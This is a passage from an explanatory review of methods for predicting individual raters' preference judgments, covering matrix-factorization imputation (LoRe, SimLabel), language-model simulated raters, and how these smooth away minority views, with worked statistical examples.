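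Lowmanstone and colleagues then trained Multitask on three of the datasets, with and without the predicted judgments, and tested it on real judgments. They scored it by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for how common each label is. Adding the predicted judgments mostly left the score unchanged or lowered it. For majority labels of politeness, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.22 when neural collaborative filtering supplied the missing judgments and to 0.34 when another Multitask model did. For individual judgments of hate speech, the overall score stayed at 0.89 or fell to 0.88. But it rose slightly on texts with little disagreement among raters and fell from 0.72 to 0.65 on those with the most. Because most texts had little disagreement, the loss on contested ones barely affected the overall score.

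Imputation appeared to help in one experiment. The researchers asked ChatGPT to predict one held-out judgment from each of the 30 least active raters in each dataset. The prompt contained up to 30 of the rater's real judgments, 30 judgments predicted by neural collaborative filtering, or both. On five of the six datasets, the predicted judgments alone worked better than the real ones alone. The F1 score rose from 0.31 to 0.60 on sentiment and from 0.49 to 0.65 on one set of social rules, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 on three others. On politeness it fell from 0.14 to 0.07.

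These gains are fragile because each score rests on only 30 answers, so one more correct answer changes the share of correct answers by about three percentage points. Lowmanstone and colleagues also reported the best result from several prompts. When they reran the sentiment test with a different introduction to the examples, the score for real judgments rose from 0.06 to 0.31, almost as large a change as the apparent benefit of imputation. Imputation did not consistently help raters who were more active. The researchers therefore suspect that it helped inactive raters only because it put more examples in the prompt.

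In a much larger follow-up, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 such methods on 46 English datasets of ratings and yes-or-no labels to find which raters the methods predict badly. They measured each rater's disagreement as the average share of other raters who gave a different judgment of the same text. For each standard deviation of additional disagreement, the squared prediction error rose by 0.025 of the squared length of the scale, or 0.4 squared points on a five-point scale. The pattern held when they left out any one of the six families of methods.

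The number of judgments a rater had given made no significant difference. This is surprising, since more judgments should make a rater's tastes easier to learn. The methods may have learned so little about individuals that extra judgments hardly helped. However, the study is correlational. Careless raters also disagree with others and are hard to predict, and the study's measure of disagreement can't distinguish them from people with a consistent minority view.

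### LoRe

A method for predicting preference judgments has to score text it has never seen, because every new chatbot response is a new item. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts matrix factorization to this case. It learns functions that compute a list of numbers for each item from its text, instead of learning each item's list directly.

An existing reward model first turns a prompt and response into 4,096 numbers. LoRe learns a few shared reward functions, R_1 to R_B, that turn these numbers into scores and, as in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, averages the scores with nonnegative weights for each rater:

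r_u = w_u1 R_1 + … + w_uB R_B

Suppose there are two functions. On item 3, the first scores the secular reply two points above the religious one, and the second does the opposite. If Dalia's weights are 0.1 and 0.9, her reward for the secular reply is 1.6 points lower than for the religious one, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 83% chance that she chooses the religious reply.

Training fits the functions and all the raters' weights together. It averages the loss over each rater's comparisons first, so people who judged many items don't dominate. For a new rater, LoRe keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights. Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 functions, so LoRe has to estimate at most 50 weights for a new rater instead of 4,096. Unlike the similar-raters method, LoRe doesn't need any two people to judge the same item, which makes it usable on PRISM.

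The original tests compared LoRe with a single reward model trained on everyone's choices. The figures below are the percentage of held-out choices that each predicted correctly, averaged over raters in the training data and new raters:

| Test | Raters | One pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very different tastes | 2,000 simulated | 86.4 | 93.8 |
| PersonalLLM, similar tastes | 2,000 simulated | 93.2 | 96.0 |
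| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training rater | 40 | 60.0 | 65.6 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training rater | 40 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| PRISM | 1,286 | 62.5 | 71.0 |

The PersonalLLM test suits LoRe unusually well. Its simulated raters are weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. Each comparison is also between a rater's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, so none are close. The Reddit data comes from real people, but LoRe's lead over the pooled model halved when the training raters supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100.

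LoRe's PRISM result no longer holds, because its published code prepared the data incorrectly. The result had looked the most relevant to chatbot preferences, and the most impressive, since LoRe had fewer than four comparisons from the average rater. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the code formatted each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could tell the two apart by punctuation in both the training and test data. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the error, accuracy in their runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe had started from. Correspondence with LoRe's creators confirmed that the error had affected their published accuracies.

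Eldagla and colleagues also tested LoRe on the English-language part of Community Alignment, using 200 raters with a median of 225 pairs each. (One choice among four responses can yield three pairs.) LoRe reproduced 99.5% of the choices in its training data but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones, about three points below the original reward model. Their own method, which splits each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal part and allows negative weights, did three points better than the original.

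All of that gain came from the shared part. When the researchers set every personal part to zero, accuracy on Community Alignment changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same when they tested only people with at least 200 or 250 pairs. For new raters, adding personal weights after five comparisons lowered accuracy by about one point, and even after 50 comparisons the weights didn't improve on the shared part. The personal weights didn't reliably help on PRISM either. This agrees with PRISM-X, where most of the benefit of training on people's preferences required no knowledge of individuals.

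The method can find strong individual differences. Eldagla and colleagues altered PRISM's data so that two groups of raters had opposite preferences along one dimension. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, and reward functions for individual raters predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single shared function. Differences that large would probably have shown up in the original data. Weaker differences might not have shown up, and tastes that the underlying reward model's numbers don't capture would not have. The result is also an average, which could hide better predictions for a few unusual raters.

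### SimLabel

LoRe learns only from the judgments raters gave. In *SimLabel*, Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025) also train on predicted judgments. Their method gives every rater a separate model and uses similar raters to fill in missing training labels. They developed it for a task in which raters label a person's emotion in a video clip, choosing from eight options.

The first step is to measure how alike each pair of raters is, using Cohen's kappa:

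κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of common items on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two people agree on 70% of clips and would agree on 40% by chance, their kappa is 0.5.

Next, each rater's model produces a probability for every emotion. If the rater labelled the clip, training moves the model's probabilities toward that label. If not, SimLabel builds a soft label from the models of the raters who did, weighting each by its similarity to the missing rater:

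p̄_k = Σ_k′ w_k′k p̂_k′

In this formula, p̂_k′ holds the probabilities from rater k′'s model and w_k′k is the weight based on kappa. Training then moves rater k's model toward p̄_k.

The method also calculates how confident each soft label is:

confidence = max(p̄) × (1 − H(p̄) / log N)

H is the entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one label and log N when the probability is spread evenly over all N labels. With eight emotions, a soft label of 80% anger and 20% sadness has a confidence of about 0.61. If the confidence reaches a threshold (0.6 worked best), SimLabel adds the most likely emotion to the dataset as though the rater had chosen it. It then recalculates the kappas, which change the soft labels in the next round.

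The main test used AMER2, a new dataset of 2,311 clips from films and television. Ten graduate students each labelled between 201 and 557 clips, leaving 76% to 91% of the clips unlabelled. With the best of three model designs, average accuracy was 0.86 when training skipped missing labels, 0.88 with the soft labels, and 0.90 when confident labels were also fed back. The student with the fewest labels gained slightly more than average, from 0.87 to 0.92. When the researchers randomly removed more labels, the total gain was five points with 20% removed and seven with 40%.

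Zhang, Lian and colleagues also compared the agreement between raters' predicted labels with the agreement between their real ones. On AMER2, the discrepancy fell from 0.22 to 0.17 with the soft labels, so the predictions reproduced the pattern of agreement among raters more closely. The gains therefore don't seem to come simply from making raters more alike.

The results on the older AMER dataset are harder to explain. Ten of its raters had labelled about a fifth of the clips, and three had labelled almost all of them. With the same model design, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points for those three but by only 2 or 3 for the other ten. Yet each of the three was missing labels for only 5 to 20 of the 5,207 clips. Filling so few gaps can't account for the improvement, though the three may have benefited indirectly if the raters' models share components.

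When SimLabel fed back only labels with a confidence of at least 0.8, its accuracy on AMER2 fell to 0.86, below the 0.88 it had reached without feedback. Zhang, Lian and colleagues suggest that too few labels qualified, but feeding back few labels should leave accuracy near 0.88, not lower it. The labels that qualified may have distorted the similarities, or the difference may be chance variation between runs.

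SimLabel would be difficult to use on most preference data because raters share too few items. Two students with 545 labels each in AMER2 would share almost 130 clips if they labelled clips at random, which is enough for a usable kappa, but most pairs of raters in HelpSteer3-Preference share no items. AMER2 also provides little evidence about minority views. The researchers screened the students on ten clips whose emotions five experts had agreed on and dismissed those who failed, which probably excluded anyone who consistently read emotions differently.

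### Raters unlike everyone else

Suppose Dalia did take part in a study that used SimLabel, and that for one item the other raters' models gave the religious reply chances of 5%, 10%, 10% and 20%. The weights in her soft label can't be negative and must sum to one for the label to be a set of probabilities, so it can put at most 20% on the religious reply. If she resembles none of the other raters, better estimates of similarity don't help, because her soft label is still a mixture of their models' predictions. Her own model can depart from that mixture because it also learns from her real choices, but when 80% or 90% of her judgments are missing, most of its training labels come from other people.

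LoRe's use of weighted averages creates a related limit, because if every shared function scores a above b, LoRe can't predict that any rater prefers b. Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated raters, some of whom liked what others disliked. With one shared function, LoRe did no better than chance, at 51%, while a version that allowed negative weights reached 89%. LoRe also reached 89% with two functions, because the second could represent the opposite taste. Its main difficulty with a rare taste is therefore learning a function for it when only a few people's comparisons reflect that taste.

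The same trade-off appears in *QuMAB* (2025), which models the correlations between raters. When 40% of the labels were removed, its average performance fell by 20.4%, compared with 27.4% for the best alternative. The paper attributes this smaller drop partly to keeping each rater's predictions consistent with patterns that raters share. That helps the model predict a typical rater with few labels, but it could mislead the model about Dalia.

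SimLabel's confidence filter adds a further bias, because a soft label is most confident when the other raters' models agree. The effect would be stronger for preferences than for emotions. With only two options, a soft label has to put about 93% on one of them to reach a confidence of 0.6. A 90% to 10% split has a confidence of only 0.48, so the item would stay empty. The filter would fill the items where nearly everyone seems to agree and leave out those where a minority view is visible.

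The feedback can then make Dalia look more conventional than she is. Suppose she and Amara have both judged the same ten items. Both chose a on three and b on one. Amara chose a and Dalia b on five others, and Amara chose b and Dalia a on the last. They agree on 40% of the items, and their kappa is −0.07. SimLabel then confidently assigns Dalia an a on ten more items where Amara also chose a. Their agreement rises to 70% and their kappa to 0.12, although Dalia has judged nothing new, so Amara's model has more influence on Dalia's soft labels in the next round.

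A researcher can also use the uncertainty in predictions to decide which judgments to collect. *Marformer* (2026) predicts a probability for each possible score in a table of items, raters and evaluation criteria. A researcher can use these probabilities to find the missing judgment that would reduce the expected error most, ask the rater for it, and stop when further answers are no longer worth their cost. Asking Dalia could recover some of her views directly, but only if the probabilities reflect how unusual she is. If the model gives her a 95% chance of choosing *a* on an item where she would choose *b*, that judgment will seem like one of the least useful to collect.

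## Simulating raters with a language model

The methods in the previous section predict Dalia's choices only from judgments in the dataset, so they have little data to use if she has judged few items, or none that other raters also judged. A language model has also learned from a lot of text by and about people. Given some information about Dalia, it can judge item 3 in her place, and it can do the same for a woman who never took part in the study. Its answers may reflect the particular person's preferences or only those of people in general.

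### Setting up a simulated rater

Researchers have to decide what to tell the model about the person. Many use a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as someone of a certain age, gender, nationality, education and so on. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), which tests models as judges of text, points out that such a prompt could move a model's judgments toward those of the named group or away from them. Demographics also don't distinguish Dalia from Bruno, as noted earlier.

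Other kinds of information can show what an individual rater prefers. Dalia might write that she wants a chatbot to respect her faith. Her past judgments might reveal preferences she didn't think to mention, and her reasons might show which feature of a reply mattered to her. If she chose the religious reply to item 1 because it was shorter, a model given only her choice could wrongly infer that she chose it for its religious content.

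A simulated rater may represent a real person or an invented one. Researchers can't check an invented rater's judgments one by one, so they have to compare a whole group of invented raters with a real population, for example by looking at how often each group chooses each answer and which answers tend to occur together.

A simulated judgment can be recorded as a single label or as a probability for each label. Suppose ten raters have the same description, seven would choose a and three would choose b, and the model correctly gives each a 70% chance of choosing a. Recording the most likely label puts an a in all ten cells, which gets seven right but leaves no record of the preference for b. Drawing each label at random with the model's probabilities gives about seven a's and three b's, but assigns the b's to random people, so only 58% of the cells are right on average (0.7² + 0.3²). Keeping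 the probabilities preserves the 70–30 split without assigning either choice to particular raters. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the most likely label is therefore best for predicting individuals, and the probabilities are best for estimating shares.

### Learning from a rater's judgments and reasons

The most detailed test of individual simulation on chatbot preferences is *PERSONAJUDGE*. Its 32 professional raters compared pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH dataset. They chose the more helpful response in one task and the more harmless one in the other, or answered "neutral". Each task had 21 raters who gave 100 judgments each, and ten raters did both. The raters then watched a replay of how they had worked through each item and explained their decisions aloud. This took about five minutes per item, while the judgment itself took less than a minute.

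The language model first predicts whether a rater would have a preference on a new item, using a prompt with examples of items the rater has judged, each marked to show whether the rater had a preference. If the model predicts no preference, the simulated judgment is neutral. Otherwise, it predicts which response the rater would choose, using a second prompt with examples of which response the rater preferred. The researchers tried one, two, four and eight examples, with or without the rater's reasons, and with or without a log of clicks and mouse movements. They did this with four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier), and tested each of the 64 resulting setups on 60 held-out judgments per rater and task.

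The table gives the percentage of judgments each method predicted correctly. The last row is calculated from the reported differences between the rule in that row and the average setup.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess among three labels | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 48.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with reasons | 58.1 | 55.8 |
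| Average of all 64 setups | 48.0 | 51.0 |
| Always the rater's own most frequent label | 49.9 | 46.8 |

The researchers recommend giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight example judgments with reasons. This setup gained 9.9 points on harmlessness over a baseline with neither examples nor reasons, so the gain combines the effects of both. Across all models and numbers of examples, adding reasons to the judgments raised average accuracy by only 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness. Adding the log of clicks and mouse movements instead of reasons lowered average accuracy. The researchers chose their recommended setup after seeing how all 64 setups performed on the test judgments, so its results probably overstate how well it works. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three setups significantly beat the same model without examples on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

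Some of the accuracy came from information about the individual rater. Using a different rater's examples lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But the average setup did not significantly beat the rule of always predicting the rater's most frequent label. The recommended setup beat that rule by eight or nine points, though the researchers did not report a significance test for this comparison.

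The way the researchers chose examples may partly explain the weak result. Whenever possible, half the examples in the first prompt were neutral, regardless of how often the rater chose neutral. The examples therefore didn't show the model that rate, which the simple rule uses. Raters answered "neutral" in 44% of harmlessness judgments. The four models did so in only 1% to 2% of cases without examples and 10% to 20% with them.

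The most relevant judgments for minority views are those in which a rater disagreed with the majority of the item's three raters. Excluding items without a majority, this happened in 20% of harmlessness judgments and 23% of helpfulness judgments. On average, the setups recovered the dissenting label 36.7% of the time for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness, compared with 33.3% for a random guess among the three labels. *PERSONAJUDGE* treats these results as a sign of individual knowledge because it compares them with always predicting the majority label, which would recover none of the dissenting labels.

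The reported figures also imply that the simulations often disagreed with the majority when the rater had agreed with it. On harmlessness, this happened in about 48% of cases, compared with 59% when the rater had dissented. That difference is in the right direction, but contested items may be harder for any judge, with or without information about the rater. The drop in accuracy when the models were given other people's examples is better evidence that they learned something about individuals.

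Raters far from the consensus were harder to simulate. The correlation between a rater's rate of disagreement and the simulation's accuracy was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. On helpfulness, how often a rater chose neutral correlated even more strongly with accuracy, at −0.89. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who were easy to simulate in one were not reliably easy in the other, so a good result for Dalia on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

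### Simulating the PRISM raters

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with a person's demographics and two short texts the person had written, one about their values and one about how they wanted an AI to behave, but no past judgments. The comparison covers 497 people and 1,855 trials. In each trial, GPT-4o ranked the four models as that person, after either reading the person's conversations or having its own conversations.

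The simulations nearly reproduced the models' overall popularity, but picked a person's favourite in only 40.1% of trials after reading the real conversations and 32.3% after holding conversations of their own, against a rough ceiling of 68.8%. GPT-4o got the overall order right when it held its own conversations, but after reading the real ones it reversed the top two models, which people had liked almost equally.

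Kirk and colleagues also compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The simulations scored 0.22 and 0.11, compared with 0.57 for people's agreement with themselves. These scores mean that GPT-4o put about 61% and 56% of pairs of models in the same order as the person, while people matched their own order on about 79%. Giving GPT-4o the person's real opening message before it held its own conversations did not noticeably help.

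The order in which the prompt listed the models also strongly influenced GPT-4o's rankings. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked the first model in the list best in 33.8% of trials and the last in 15.0%. When it held its own conversations, these figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. People showed only a slight bias toward the last position. Because the order was random in every trial, GPT-4o's bias helped each model about equally often and largely cancelled out of the overall ranking. But the favourite it predicted for an individual was often just the model listed first. Kirk and colleagues recommend randomizing the order. To protect individual predictions, researchers would also have to repeat each judgment in several orders and combine the answers.

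### How averages can be right when individual predictions are wrong

Even a simulation with no information about individuals can reproduce a population's preferences. The human rankings in PRISM-X imply that the four models had a 31%, 30%, 22% and 17% chance of being a person's favourite. Suppose that a simulation picked a favourite for each person at random with exactly these chances. With enough people, its overall ranking would be perfect, yet it would match the individual only 26% of the time:

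0.31² + 0.30² + 0.22² + 0.17² ≈ 0.26

Always naming the most popular model would raise this to 31%. GPT-4o's 40.1% is clearly better, so it used some information about the person or the conversations. After holding its own conversations, it scored 32.3%, hardly better than the 31% achieved by ignoring the person.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured this problem in four public datasets of human answers. They split each answer into the item mean and the person's departure from it. Much of the accuracy that earlier studies reported came from predicting the item mean. The models explained little of the departures, which distinguish Dalia from everyone else.

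Noise does not account for this failure. In one of the datasets, the same people had answered the same questions twice, so Ahn and colleagues could separate stable differences from passing ones. More than half of the variance in the departures was stable, but the language model recovered only about a tenth of this stable part. Richer personas, other models and fine-tuning on human answers still failed to recover most of it. The datasets covered human behaviour generally, not preferences between chatbot responses, but the method would also work for such preferences if raters repeated some items.

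For estimating what a population prefers, accurate averages may be enough, especially if researchers correct them with real judgments, as a later section explains.

### Whether more detail helps

The evidence suggests that adding demographic details to a rater's description won't fix poor predictions. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the characteristics used in persona prompts usually explain less than 10% of the variation in people's judgments of text. Even a model that used these characteristics perfectly would therefore miss most individual differences.

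In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave language models eight characteristics of each respondent, including age, education, income and religion, and had them answer 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey. Adding these characteristics changed the share of answers that exactly matched the respondent's from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B. Neither overall change was significant. The largest changes tended to occur in small groups and could go either way. For the four farm owners in the sample, accuracy fell by 2.4 points with Llama-2-13B and rose by 5.9 with Qwen3-4B. Much of this may be chance because the group is so small, but such changes would still distort a dataset that relied on simulated answers for small groups.

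Both models are small, but results for larger models are also mixed. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) studied how people's opinions change. Removing demographics from the persona made Qwen3-32B less accurate, but removing personality traits as well made it more accurate. Across models, leaving out this information had no consistent effect.

A person's earlier answers help more, though the gain is still modest. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a long-running Dutch survey to predict 500 people's answers from 2023 onward, giving GPT-5.4 progressively more information about each person's background and earlier answers. The table shows the results for the survey's regular questions on subjects such as health, work and politics. A distance of zero in the last column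 means that the simulated and real answers have the same distribution.

| Information about the person | Exact matches | Distance from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background characteristics | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

All this information raised individual accuracy by only 5.3 points but brought the distribution of answers much closer to the real one. Gemini 3 Flash reached up to 53.6% exact matches, slightly better than GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached up to 51.0%, slightly worse. These models are much newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap between good averages and poor individual predictions also exists in newer models.

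Jia and colleagues' simulations came closest to the real distributions of answers on family, politics, values and religion, where people's answers are relatively stable or follow from their circumstances. They were further off on personality, leisure and social life. Predictions of individual answers were best when most people answered a question the same way, and worst for questions that divided people and for people with unusual patterns of answers.

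This doesn't contradict the hypothesis in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* that personas help most on questions with varied answers. A model needs no persona to predict an answer that nearly everyone gives. On a divisive question, a persona may improve the prediction considerably and still leave it less accurate than predictions on questions where nearly everyone agrees.

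Accuracy in the Dutch study hardly differed by gender, age or type of household, so a researcher who checked only those groups would have missed the errors for people with rare patterns of answers. Jia and colleagues also sorted the real and simulated people into groups with similar answers. In almost every setup, the two groupings agreed no better than chance, and in the best one the agreement was 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the same happened with chatbot preferences, a dataset of simulated raters could have realistic totals for every item and still not contain the real types of rater.

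### Simulated raters who are too alike

If all the simulated raters give the same answer, the differences between rater types are lost. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, used GPT-4.1 to repeat 29 studies in which 2,073 people had chosen between visual designs, such as app layouts. The model simulated either one person at a time or a whole audience in batches of 20 answers. The researchers work for UXtweak, the platform that had hosted the studies.

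Simulating people one at a time produced far too little variety. On a scale from 0, where everybody picks the same design, to 1, where the designs are equally popular, the real choices averaged 0.86 and the individually simulated ones 0.28. Simulating an audience gave 0.93, slightly too even. The distribution of choices differed significantly from the real one in 91% of tasks with individual simulation and 44% with audiences. Kuric and colleagues drew answers at the model's standard level of randomness, so the uniformity did not come from recording only the most likely label. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found even less variety in tests of where people first click on a page. The individually simulated participants had different personas, but between them they chose an average of only 1.16 different options per task.

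Simulating an audience gives a better estimate of how raters divide on an item, but it doesn't show which rater gave which answer, which is needed to fill a rater-by-item matrix. Simulating one rater at a time fills the cells, but may give nearly all of them the same answer.

Neither more detail nor a newer model solved the problem in the design tests. Removing the description of the audience had no significant effect on GPT-4.1's results. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on the most popular design in 65% of tasks, compared with 53% for GPT-4.1, but this difference may be due to chance because there were only 78 tasks. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that simulated people often became more alike as researchers added attributes to their personas, although some combinations of attributes worked better than others.

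*More Is Not More* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. A prominent attribute may evoke a stereotype, so that a persona described as religious gives conventionally religious answers to everything. When a persona combines several attributes, the model may also answer as a typical person with those attributes would. Training models to play personas does not necessarily help. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), supervised training for this purpose narrowed the simulated population without making individual personas more accurate, and reinforcement learning narrowed it further.

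The evidence of uniformity in PRISM-X comes from the simulated people's messages, not their rankings of the models. Kirk and colleagues found that the messages GPT-4o wrote varied much less between simulated people than real people's messages did between real people, most of all in conversations about emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o often raised general policy questions such as universal basic income, while only real people brought up subjects such as abortion or the war between Israel and the Palestinians. If simulated raters also wrote the prompts for a preference dataset, some of the most divisive items might be missing.

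A simulated population can also look varied on each item and still lack people with unusual combinations of views. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared simulated and real answers to three US surveys, using models from three families. The simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated people's answers as it did for real people.

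This can make minority views look rarer than they are. Suppose opinion divides evenly on each of two yes-or-no questions. If the correlation between the answers is ρ, the share of people who answer yes to one and no to the other is (1 − ρ)/2. With a correlation of 0.2, 40% of people have mixed views. If a simulation triples the correlation to 0.6, that share falls to 20%, but each question still divides evenly, so checking one question at a time would not reveal the loss. A reward model trained on such simulated raters, as some in a later section are, would learn from data with half as many people with mixed views as there really are.

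Making the answers more random is a poor way to reduce the excessive correlations. Bang and colleagues tried raising the randomness of the models' answers, asking for diversity and adding life stories to the personas, but these changes weakened the correlations mainly by adding noise. With Qwen models, the simulated people's answers were only 33% to 59% as stable as those of real people questioned ten days apart. When the researchers forced each simulated person to answer consistently, the improvement disappeared.

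Their alternative is to build stable differences into the personas. Each simulated person has a level of political engagement, a set of priorities and certain issues on which they disagree with their party. Less engaged people disagree on more issues. The method then adjusts the answers to match real survey results, both overall and within each party. This works for invented raters because only the number of people holding each combination of views has to be right. For a real rater such as Dalia, the researchers would also need her own judgments to learn on which issues she differs from people like her.

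## Why predictions drift toward the most common kind of rater

The methods in the last two sections work very differently, but many of their errors make unusual raters look more like everyone else. This drift of predicted judgments toward the average or the most common type of rater is called smoothing. Better models reduce it but can't eliminate it. Even with an exact description of how each type of rater judges, a model would still smooth its predictions when a given rater's type was uncertain.

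### Two types of rater

Suppose 80% of raters belong to type A and 20% to type B. On a certain item, type A raters choose response 1 with probability 0.9 and type B raters with probability 0.2. A model that knows these figures but has no history for a rater should predict the weighted average:

P(response 1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

This average is correct for the population, but it is 14 percentage points too low for type A and 56 points too high for type B. The error is smaller for type A because that group is larger and has more weight in the average.

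If a researcher fills each cell with the likelier answer, every rater appears to prefer response 1, and support for response 2 falls from 24% to zero. Two thirds of the lost support came from type B raters. Yet 76% of the filled cells are right, and no other method would get more right on average without more information about the raters.

### What a short history can rescue

Past judgments can reveal a rater's type. Suppose a rater once made a judgment that type B raters make with probability 0.8 and type A raters with probability 0.1, such as choosing a religious reply that most people rejected. By Bayes' rule,

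P(type B | judgment) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 2/3

The prediction for response 1 is then 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.9, or about 0.43, so response 2 is now the more likely answer. A second judgment of the same kind raises the chance of type B to 16/17 and lowers the prediction to about 0.24, close to the correct 0.2.

But type B raters make the opposite judgment a fifth of the time. If that is the only judgment on record, the prediction rises to 0.86, which is worse than having no history. The table averages over all the histories that raters of each type might have:

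| Past judgments | Average prediction for type A | Average prediction for type B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Type known | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Predictions for type A raters start close to the true value and stay close. After two judgments, the average prediction for type B raters is still twice the true value, even though the model's inference is correct.

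Predicting rarer types of rater takes a longer history of judgments. If type B made up only 2% of raters, one judgment typical of that type would lower the prediction only to 0.80, and two would lower it to 0.50. Response 2 would become the more likely answer only after three such judgments in a row.

A rater's past judgments can't reveal every view. If both types would have made the same judgments, those judgments don't distinguish them, so 20 comparisons of computer code may reveal nothing about Dalia's taste in religious replies. If hardly any type B raters took part, the model also can't learn that type B exists, so it can't identify her as one. Even identifying Dalia as type B only brings the prediction for her to 0.2, so the model will probably still be wrong if she is one of the few in her group who prefer response 1 here.

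### Three ways to fill a cell

The three ways of recording a simulated judgment also apply to any empty cell: the likeliest label, the probability (here 0.76, which is also the mean) or a random draw. For 100 raters with no history, they have these average results:

| Method | Support for response 2 from type A | Support for response 2 from type B | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real judgments | 8 | 16 | |
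| Likeliest label | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Mean | 19.2 | 4.8 | 0.18 |
| Random draw | 19.2 | 4.8 | 0.36 |

The mean and the draw both preserve the total of 24 but assign most of it to the wrong people. A draw gives type B raters response 1 in 76% of cases, although only 20% of them would choose it. With two past judgments per rater, the 76% falls to 41%.

### What the mean discards

The law of total variance shows how much variety is lost when a researcher fills cells with means. Let Y be 1 if a rater chooses response 1 and 0 otherwise, and let H be everything the model knows about the rater. Then

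Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | H]) + E[Var(Y | H)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the predictions. The second is the variance that remains among raters the model cannot distinguish. Filling in judgments with means keeps the first term and discards the second, so even perfectly calibrated predictions vary less than real judgments unless the model can predict every judgment with certainty.

In the two-type example, the total variance is 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.182. If the model is given each rater's type, its predictions have a variance of 0.078, which is 43% of the total. If it is given two past judgments per rater instead, the share is 27%. With one judgment it is 18%, and with none it is 0%.

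Some of the discarded variance is temporary noise, and the rest comes from real differences between raters that the model hasn't detected. In the datasets that Lowmanstone and colleagues filled in, the discarded variance may have been noise.

The loss is greatest at the extremes. In *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, van Buuren (2026) simulated data in which the available information predicted the outcome only weakly, then removed half the outcomes. Originally, 10% of cases lay above a high cutoff. Filling the gaps with means reduced that share to 5.4%, or to 3.9% when the gaps were concentrated among cases with high values on one predictor. Filling them with random draws kept the share at 10%, although the squared error was twice as large.

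Filling in missing values with means also raised the correlation between the outcome and one predictor from 0.48 to 0.60. In preference data, this could make age or religion seem to predict people's judgments better than it does, because every filled-in value follows the model's rule exactly.

Copying answers from similar people can cause the same problem. In *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation*, Näf (2026) used a deliberately difficult simulation to estimate the 10th percentile. Filling gaps from the most similar rows, much as the similar-raters method does, gave a worse estimate than ignoring the missing values.

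### Filling the matrix several times

Drawing each missing judgment once preserves variety, but it treats a guess as data. Multiple imputation instead creates several copies of the matrix, keeping the real judgments and randomly drawing the missing ones again for each copy. The researcher analyses each copy separately and combines the results.

Murray (2018), in *Multiple Imputation*, sets out the standard rules for combining them. The pooled estimate is the average of the M estimates, and its variance is

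T = Ū + (1 + 1/M) B

Here Ū is the average sampling variance within the copies, and B is the variance of the estimates between copies. Suppose 75 of 100 raters judged an item, and the estimates of support for response 2 from five filled copies were 20%, 24%, 22%, 27% and 22%. The pooled estimate is 23%. Ū is about 17.7 squared percentage points and B is 7, so T is about 26.1 and the standard error is 5.1 points. A researcher who filled the matrix only once would report a standard error of about 4.2 points, because single imputation leaves out B.

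The draws must also reflect uncertainty about the model. Murray recommends first drawing the model's parameters from the range that the data allow, then drawing the missing judgments. For the two-type model, this means drawing each type's size and choice probabilities, then Dalia's type, and finally all her missing judgments given that type.

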